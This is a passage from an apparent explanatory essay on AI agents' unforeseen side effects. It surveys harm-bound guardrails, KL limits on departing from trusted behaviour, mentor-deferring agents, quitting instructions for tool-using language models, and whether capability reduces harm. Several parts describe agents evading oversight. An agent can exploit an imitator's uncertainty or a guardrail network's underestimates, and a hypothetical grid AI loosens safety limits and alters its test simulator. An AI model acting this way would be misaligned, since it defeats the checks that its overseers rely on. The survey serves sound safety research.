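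### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

A separate safety check can also be pessimistic. It estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high, while the agent goes on maximising reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a check's estimates are reliable. The check needs information about what counts as harm, and a perfect reward function would supply it.

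The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people who each have a theory about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, the member with the true theory may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the risk. The guardrail can leave out the least plausible theories.

The cautious guardrail keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose theories A, B and C again have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and give an action a 0.1%, 1% and 90% chance of causing harm. The average risk is about 2%, so a guardrail that averages and blocks anything above 5% lets the action through. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cautious guardrail keeps A and B and also lets the action through. With $\alpha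 = 0.01$, it also keeps C and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates an action's risk. For a 99% guarantee and a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$. This condition has no term like $c$ because only the true theory has to remain in the set, not a doctored copy of it.

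If every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, the guardrail eventually needs to consider only the theory for which probability times predicted harm is highest. The proof doesn't show how much data this takes. It also doesn't apply to most agents, since their actions change what they observe next.

The test for these guardrails was a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depended on ten known features and ten hidden numbers, all either 0 or 1. The agent tried to earn as much as possible, but a payout above a certain limit made the machine explode and ended the game. A game lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent played 10,000 games with each guardrail.

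With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, the machine often exploded, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The proof therefore applies when $\alpha$ is so small that the guardrail stops the agent from doing much.

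For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that knew the true theory. Even this guardrail allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried that much risk, 93% of 25-step games would end in an explosion. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low if the agent acts often enough. A limit of one in a million per action would still permit a 63% chance of disaster over a million actions.

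Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Computing the probabilities of all the theories is hard, and finding the most alarming plausible theory for each proposed action is harder. A neural network could approximate both, but it would make errors. The agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, in which case the optimizer's curse would affect the guardrail's estimates too.

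The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, about this work, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what it is meant to prove. The condition that the true theory is in the set is a good example. Before Castle Bravo, a committee that considered only theories in which lithium-7 was inert would have underestimated the yield even if it had adopted the most alarming one.

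### From harm bounds to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger system based on the same idea. The system, called Scientist AI, would predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would block another system's action if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if the action would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. It could also refuse questions about scenarios it considers almost impossible. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has zero probability, so an estimate of harm in such a scenario would be unreliable. Refusing is a useful safeguard for some novel actions because the system stops when it can't make a reliable prediction.

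*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because it has acquired hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few possible predictors do this, and that training never rewards a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

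This answers a different worry from unforeseen side effects. The paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. For example, an honest predictor that didn't know about the loose floorboard would report that the short route was safe. The paper also defines safety relative to the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form from the available data, and leaves open whether those beliefs cover the relevant hazards. LawZero, the research organisation behind the work, notes in its summary that the argument alone doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

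### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can also limit how far an agent departs from a policy they trust. Developers often do this with language models. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice,

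$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ and $\pi_0(a)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to action $a$. If the base policy never takes an action, a policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite divergence. A strict limit on the divergence therefore rules out anything the base policy would never do.

The base policy, however, is only a model of trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator has to be uncertain in new situations. Suppose a trusted person would never carry a load past the vase. An imitator that has never seen her in such a room can't be sure of this, and may give the action a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes the action then has a divergence from the imitator of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, while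 its divergence from the person herself would be infinite.

The paper proves this using almost the same construction as the precedent theorem. Any model of the trusted person has a doctored copy in which she behaves as usual until some unprecedented event and maximises reward from then on. No data from before the event can refute the copy, so an ideal Bayesian imitator has to give it some probability. After the event, an agent can therefore follow the reward-maximising policy with only limited divergence from the imitator. The limit is low if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on behaving this way. The doctored copy makes Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious because that agent considers the worst case, but here it permits recklessness because the agent can choose whichever of the imitator's possibilities suits it best.

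More training data hardly helps. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, and so harder to exploit, but that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

The researchers looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Each agent played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The base model played the student and also served as the base policy. Each agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens (words and word fragments).

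The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. An agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that teachers in real conversations are persistently silent even that often.

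Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the base model to the agents with a budget of 10 in 85% of cases, the base model to those with a budget of 20 in 89%, and the smaller budget to the larger one in 82%. The experiments involved only a few agents, and the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. The reward was also obviously imperfect, since a perfect reward function would give an agent no reason to respond to the student with silence.

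The theorem still applies to an agent with a perfect reward function, because it concerns policies that are nearly the best according to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a novel plan looks excellent because those beliefs omit a hazard. The limit on divergence was supposed to rule out plans that a trusted person would never carry out. But if the imitator assigns some probability to her carrying out this one, the agent can do so without exceeding the limit.

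Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these models is correct and the person would never take some action, the imitator gives that action a probability of 0, so no divergence budget is large enough to permit it. The researchers sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

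Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic models. Designers might approximate it by training several networks separately and using the lowest probability that any of them gives. The researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks together cover every important possibility. Networks trained on the same data may all lack the same information, so even their lowest estimate could be too high.

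## Asking someone else before acting

If someone in the household knows about the loose floorboard, the robot can let that person carry the box and watch which way they go, instead of finding out by breaking the vase. Pessimistic agents hand control to a mentor when they rate every option as bad. Other agents rely on a mentor more systematically, to learn about dangers without trying anything dangerous.

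### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent explores enough to master every computable environment, it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself. Their alternative, Mentee, outperformed three such explorers in a grid with traps. Mentee never experiments by itself. At each step, it either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor choose, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more by doing so.

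Mentee has beliefs about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It uses KL divergence to measure how far an observation moves these beliefs. Suppose the robot isn't sure that the floor is sound, but knows that the mentor will take the short route if it is and the long route if it isn't. Watching the mentor once would settle the question. If the robot thinks both are equally likely, it expects to gain 1 bit of information. If it is 99.5% sure that the floor is sound, it expects to gain only 0.045 bits.

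The probability that Mentee defers is

$$\beta = \sum_{m\geq 1} c_m \sum_{0\leq k<m} \min\left(1,\ \eta V_{m,k}/m\right), \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by watching the mentor for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. Each weight $c_m$ applies to $m$ terms, and the weights of all the terms add up to 1, so $\beta$ can't exceed 1. The formula includes expectations from earlier steps so that the mentor has a chance of staying in control for $m$ steps in a row.

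Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, and if it kept deferring at some minimum rate, it would eventually learn more than that amount. The second holds because Mentee comes to predict accurately what its own policy and the mentor's would earn, so it wouldn't stay with the worse one. Both proofs assume that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's real policy, and that its planning horizon stays bounded, but they don't assume that the mentor performs well.

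In the grid experiment, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than this mentor on average over 20 runs, and deferred to it on about 6.7% of steps. Mentee could do better because it needed the mentor only to find the squares that dispensed rewards. It could then return to those squares, while the mentor would have kept moving at random.

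Mentee's exploration is therefore as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee its safety when it acts by itself. They note that it could generalise badly and walk into a trap while trying to earn reward. The robot that is 99.5% sure of the floor expects to learn very little from the mentor, so it will probably act by itself and go past the table.

### Checking for traps before each action

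Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning adds a check on the agent's actions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If any doesn't, the agent lets the mentor choose.

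The check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never destroys long-term value. A hypothesis in which the board is loose must therefore also predict that the mentor never carries a box across it. As long as that hypothesis is on the list, the robot won't cross the board with a box by itself, however unlikely a loose board seems.

The mentor must also have at least a small chance of taking a best action in every state, but can otherwise be quite incompetent. In a problem without traps, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies. The agent can learn to do much better than such a mentor, because Kosoy's theorem limits the agent's loss relative to the best possible policy.

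In the theorem, the bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent's effective horizon 10,000 times longer. The regret bound then becomes ten times smaller, and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

The bound gets worse quickly as the number of hypotheses, $N$, grows, because it includes a factor of $N^{1.5}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would then guarantee nothing unless the agent's time horizon exceeded a trillion steps. Kosoy also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that one of the hypotheses is true. If no hypothesis includes loose floorboards, the robot has no reason to delegate.

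### Making both harm and questions rare

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a list of possible environments. In its model, the payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these payoffs and can only ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

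The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any other situation $x'$

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

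The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant $L$.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about a vanishing share of situations, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In an example based on their proof, an agent faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and can ask someone else what to do in 1,000 of them. The range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

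The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all million situations is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension of a known set of policies that includes the mentor's. For two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. If every policy in the set switches from one action to the other at a single cut-off, always in the same direction, the dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 sections, it is 10,000. They prove that if the dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated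 in a few places, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite, the same is possible for any sequence of situations.

The algorithm has two parts. A standard learning method, Hedge, gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, so that the agent makes few mistakes. The agent also asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, so that each mistake carries little risk. If the agent faces a million situations, each described by a single number, then leaving out constants and logarithms, it asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%.

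The guarantee becomes much weaker if it takes more numbers to describe a situation. The table gives the share of steps on which the agent asks according to the bound, again without constants and logarithms:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These figures are upper limits, so a real agent might need to ask fewer questions. Still, a camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the theorem is useful for a household robot only if a much shorter description captures everything that matters for safety.

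In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that have to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The number of possible states can be infinite, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would from the same starting state, so an agent that does as well as possible in Hutter's hell is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the average regret per step and the rate of questions both go to zero. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in this one, without modification.

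Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward, while Plaut's only approaches the reward its mentor gets. However, Plaut's agent doesn't need a finite list of states or hypotheses. Plaut says the algorithm isn't meant for practical use. Among other things, it has to calculate the distance between situations perfectly, which he considers unrealistic.

### Learning when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the agent do nothing instead of asking a mentor. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and for each new input it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0 and doesn't show the agent what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

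An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a fixed, fully familiar point, where committing earns a positive reward. The reward for committing can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always commits to its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. This happens if the reward for committing falls steadily with distance and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Many standard algorithms make this mistake because they start by trying every action once.

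Caution can't help if every input is extremely unfamiliar. Committing might earn a reward of 1 every time or lose an enormous amount, and the agent can find out which only by taking the risk.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only near the familiar point. If it plans for $T$ steps, it always abstains on inputs farther than $\ln T$ from that point. It divides the closer region into small cells and commits in each cell until it has enough evidence that committing there is harmful. With $L = 1$ and a million steps, the distance limit is about 13.8. The agent can then lose at most about 14 on any one input, which is little compared with the million it might gain in total.

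The average regret per step goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the agent knows $L$ and how noisy its rewards are. However, any mistake in this model causes a fixed loss, which becomes negligible as the number of steps $T$ grows, whereas a trap would reduce the agent's reward at every later step. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it wouldn't be for a car at speed on a motorway.

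### Blocking, asking and quitting in practice

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues proposed letting the agent act unless a person blocks the action as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the person can recognise every dangerous action, because it hardly interferes with an otherwise successful agent.

They doubt that people can always do this in complex environments. People avoid some dangerous actions only because those actions are too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them, and they may not recognise the danger when an agent is about to try one. For example, someone who has only used bleach by itself has never produced chlorine gas, but might not object when a robot adds bleach to an acidic cleaner. Mentee would be safe with this person as long as it only watched them clean.

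Checking every action also takes a lot of time. If an agent trains for a million steps, a person who spends one second checking each would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

Agents that ask for help need much less supervision, but they have to know when to ask. Czempin and colleagues (2026) tested this in CoinRun, the game in which trained agents ran past the coin once it was moved from the end of the level. According to Plaut, who worked on the experiment, the agent had learned to collect the coin in about 95% of training levels. In the test levels, it could ask for help at any step, and a mentor then played the rest of the level. The researchers measured how much reward each method of deciding when to ask earned for a given share of levels in which the agent asked.

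Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asks whenever the probability it gives its most likely action is below a threshold. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. More complex methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including one that uses an ensemble of networks, did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suggests that these methods missed the change because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those researchers usually test them on.

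The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it will ask in 18% of levels that last 20 steps and in 87% of levels that last 200. The rule is a good way to notice a lack of progress, and it is safe here because running to the wall does no harm. Plaut points out that the rule would be much less useful if pursuing the wrong goal were harmful. For example, a robot that breaks a vase in its third second would probably not have asked by then.

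Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether language model agents could avoid harm by quitting. They gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools over several steps, in a simulated environment called ToolEmu. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut reports the average changes compared with the same agents without any mention of quitting:

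| Instruction to the agent | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit in certain risky situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The second instruction was to quit if, for example, the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models improved most in safety, by 0.64 on average, but some of them also lost more helpfulness than the open-weight models.

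This is a large benefit for a few added sentences. But Plaut acknowledges that the researchers used only one benchmark, and that the instruction to be careful may have helped even without the option to quit, since they didn't test the two separately. The instruction also relies on the agent to recognise the risk, so an agent that wrongly believes it has ruled out negative consequences will continue.

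### Knowing when to ask

Language models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and looked at the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct, and the match was no better in more capable chat models. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model that assigns 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its probabilities are inaccurate, but it could avoid every mistake by asking for help whenever the probability is below 0.85.

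A multiple-choice question, however, includes the right answer among its options. An agent may be confident that an action is safe only because it has not considered the side effect the action will cause.

Similarity can also mislead an agent. Suppose the robot has often crossed the loose board without a load, and its description of the room places crossing with a box only 0.01 away from crossing without one. The mentor knows that crossing with a box has a 20% chance of causing an accident and would take the long route. For local generalization to hold, $L$ must be at least $0.2/0.01 = 20$, and the limit on the agent's regret grows in proportion to $L$. The robot's rule for when to ask doesn't use $L$, so the robot may treat the crossing as familiar and not ask.

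Plaut discusses a similar case in which an X-ray shows a spot 3.1 millimetres wide and the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 millimetres. He replies that a better description would put 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart, and that the agent doesn't need this description explicitly as long as it can detect that a case is unfamiliar. That is true, but whoever designs or trains the detector has to make it sensitive to the right differences. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors measure similarity in a suitable way, and the CoinRun results aren't encouraging.

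### When the mentor doesn't know either

The guarantees for Mentee and for Plaut and colleagues' agents compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor doesn't know about the floorboard and carries boxes across it, the robot can break the vase and still meet the guarantee. Kosoy's theorem wouldn't apply, because it assumes a mentor who never falls into a trap.

Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent at all. This is sensible advice where people have long experience, as in surgery or driving. But when an action is truly new, nobody can be sure that the mentor is safe. If an agent had asked Thomas Midgley in 1930 whether to fill refrigerators with CFCs, he would have confidently said yes, even though he was well informed.

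A mentor can still prevent many side effects that the agent doesn't foresee, because they are often obvious to someone else. Most adults know that people in some countries sleep on the floor, and anyone who had stood on the loose board could have warned the robot. Asking doesn't help when nobody has the knowledge the agent lacks.

### Whether people have time to answer

Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps in the grid. A robot that made one decision per second and deferred at that rate would ask its mentor about 240 questions an hour. If each answer took 15 seconds, one robot would take up all of one person's time. One person could supervise 1,000 robots only if each asked no more than about once every four hours.

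Plaut accepts that requests for help may become unmanageable when each supervisor has too many agents. His main reply is that agents that ask only when unsure need far less attention than agents that need constant watching. He says nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead companies to do it anyway, which is why he studies agents that have to be cautious without help. Because people may respond too slowly, he wants an agent to do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until it gets an answer.

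Another AI system could answer the questions faster. Plaut objects that it might fail in unfamiliar situations just as the first one does.

Another objection is that an agent with bad goals wouldn't ask. Plaut agrees, and says his approach is meant to be part of training rather than a way to catch such agents later. He would make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask. But an agent with a perfect reward function has no such uncertainty, so it has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about the consequences of its actions.

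In the living room, the robot's reason to ask can be very weak. The short route is worth 6 points if the floor is sound and −14 if the board is loose, and the long route is worth 3. If the robot is 99.5% sure the floor is sound, it expects an answer to change its route only 0.5% of the time, saving 17 points when it does. It therefore values the answer at $0.005 \times 17 = 0.085$ points. If the delay from asking would lose it more than that, it will go past the table without asking, even though the board is actually loose and an answer would have saved it 17 points.

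## Whether more capable agents cause fewer unforeseen harms

The robot in the living room won't ask about the floor if it would lose more than 0.085 points by waiting for an answer. Suppose a more capable robot can test a floorboard with one foot, losing 0.01 points. The test is worth that loss, so the robot finds the loose board and takes the long route. It has the same reward function and first estimate of the danger as the original robot, and differs only in its abilities.

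### The case that capability is the cure

An agent with a perfect reward function has good reasons to become safer as it becomes more capable. Better predictions bring it more reward, so it benefits from learning how its surroundings work. It also benefits from checking an action beforehand whenever it expects the check to save more reward than it gives up by checking, and a more capable agent can often check with less time and effort. If it can't check, it can choose an action whose effects it understands better. A more capable agent may also be able to repair more of the damage it does, such as by replacing a broken vase.

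In an online discussion about whether reward is enough to make advanced AI safe, one safety researcher wrote that an AI with a perfect motivation system would leave no safety problem to solve, as long as its motivation stayed perfect while it learned new things. The researcher distinguished this motivation, meaning what the AI wants after training, from the reward signal used to train it. For any motivation that the AI's knowledge allows, some reward signal could in principle produce it, but people might be unable to calculate that signal in practice. The researcher's claim therefore applies to an agent that already holds a perfect reward function and acts on it.

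Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as a safety problem. A perfectly motivated agent tries to be safe, but whether it succeeds also depends on its ability and information. Someone who doesn't count failed attempts as safety problems can accept the claim and still expect the agent to break vases by accident.

### Mistakes as a category of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division. It describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it covers four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend, and in a mistake, it causes such harm without knowing. Structural risks come from interactions among many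 people, organisations and AI systems. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, which causes a power cut.

The paper uses "know" very broadly. An AI knows about a harm if the information needed to predict it is present in the AI or its training, even if the AI can't put it into words. If the robot's sensors had recorded the board moving, and researchers could detect this information inside its network, the broken vase would arguably count as misalignment, even though the robot meant no harm. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

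Most unforeseen side effects count as mistakes. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties it didn't expect. Their main approach to misalignment is to give human overseers everything the AI knows about its plans, for example by asking it to describe a plan's main side effects. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help with the compound, because the AI doesn't know about the danger either.

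Even so, they leave mistakes out of most of their plan. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Existing defences against attackers should also prevent harm from accidents. Engineers have long experience of keeping human errors from turning into disasters, and their methods should work for AI errors too. Finally, mistakes happen because an AI lacks ability or information, and many people are already working to make AI more capable.

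When more assurance is needed, the paper recommends keeping AI out of situations where a few actions could do severe harm. It also suggests putting each action through a separate safety check, as one system for cooling data centres did, and moving gradually from low-stakes to high-stakes use, as developers of self-driving cars do.

These measures are sensible, and the high threshold for severe harm excludes most accidents in a living room. But they work best against dangers people have already identified. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, reached a boat outside the announced danger zone. A safety check also has to predict what an action will do, so it can miss the same side effect the agent missed.

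A more capable agent may also lack information it needs to avoid harm. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important facts in conversation rather than in digital records. A more capable AI that reads only the records would still miss those facts unless it realised it should ask. Similarly, an AI that works on one small part of a large task may not know the goals and constraints that apply to the whole.

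The paper's optimistic conclusion has two exceptions. The first is military use, where competition may lead people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The second is research, where an AI might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. The paper's example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have warned about it, but had they not, an AI might have created it unaware of the risks. The second exception is large because original research is among the main things people want highly capable AI to do.

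### Competence with a wrong objective and with a right one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that competence is the source of danger when the objective is wrong. One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it probably can't write a change that the engineers would accept. But a superintelligent AI rewarded for reducing power cuts could find that most of them are protective shutdowns. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger those shutdowns and alter the simulator that is supposed to test its code. There would be fewer power cuts but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

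The designers could correct this particular flaw, but the paper argues that there are too many possible flaws to exclude in advance. Its main theorem gives a minimum for $I$, the number of bits of information that the stated reward function must contain about the true one if the agent is to be safe:

$$I \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. The smaller number $u$ is slightly above the value people could expect if a capable agent pursued a goal unrelated to their preferences. An outcome is a complete course of events, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could deliberately bring about the easiest one to achieve.

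With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. They must supply so much because most good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, and the agent then needs information about which of the others are good. The theorem assumes that the agent can't generalise from one outcome to a similar one. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the amount of information required would probably still be prohibitive.

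A perfect reward function contains all this information by definition, and in that case the model supports the optimistic view. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ in the actual environment, which nobody knows in advance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi V(\pi)\right] \;\geq\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi)\right]$$

The left side is how well an agent with the right objective can expect to do if it learns the environment before choosing, and the right side is the best it can expect to do if it chooses without learning anything. Knowledge therefore never makes this agent worse off on average, so catastrophe can no longer arise in the way the paper describes.

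However, the agent in this model knows exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, so it can't underestimate the danger of a loose floorboard. The model therefore shows that competence is safe if the agent has a perfect objective and knows all the probabilities. It doesn't cover an agent that has a perfect objective but is capable in some ways and ignorant in others.

The remedies also differ. For an agent with a faulty reward function, the paper recommends limiting capability, either by keeping the agent close to a base policy or by stopping its training early. It treats both as ways to limit how much the agent learns about its environment. If the reward function is right and the world model is wrong, stopping training early could make matters worse. Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy may still help, since it keeps the agent away from many novel actions.

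### When abilities grow faster than knowledge

Three versions of the robot, all with the same perfect reward function, show how greater capability can first increase harm and then reduce it. The first robot is too clumsy for the narrow gap beside the table, so it takes the long route, which is worth 3. The second can fit through the gap but has no information about the loose board. It estimates the short route's value at 5.9 and takes it, although the true value is −14. The third can also test the floor, so it takes the long route, and checking reduces its reward very little.

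Whether capability reduces unforeseen harm therefore depends partly on whether agents become able to do something before they can predict its effects. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a reason to expect this order in some kinds of work. Its example is an AI asked to cure cancer. People can describe the result they want but not the steps, and each new obstacle may require a strategy that nobody has used before. Even an AI with the right goals would face these obstacles and have to learn new facts and skills along the way, which would change how it behaves and cause further distribution shift.

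People also give more work to agents that perform well. In an invented example, an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent disaster on each task and does 10,000 tasks, so the total risk is about 1%. Its successor is ten times safer on each task, but people give it 2 million tasks, and the total risk rises to about 18%. The successor does far more useful work, so the higher risk might be acceptable if the accidents were small, but it is much harder to accept if one accident would end the work for good.

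An agent with a perfect reward function would take into account the combined risk of all its tasks, and might turn down work if it knew the real risk. But it can't do this if it estimates the risk of each task at zero. Copies of the same agent would share this error, so using many of them would repeat it in many places at once.

### Skill and side effects in SafeLife

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh measured how side effects changed as agents received more training. They used SafeLife, the grid world also used to test impact penalties. The agents had to create patterns in marked places and then reach an exit. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 or 30 million steps, then tested each agent, along with one that acted at random, on 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty levels.

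The table shows reward as a share of the maximum available. The side-effect score runs from 0, when the agent leaves the existing green patterns alone, to 1, when it destroys all of them.

| Agent | Training steps | Average reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
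| PPO | 5 million | 0.66 | 0.32 |
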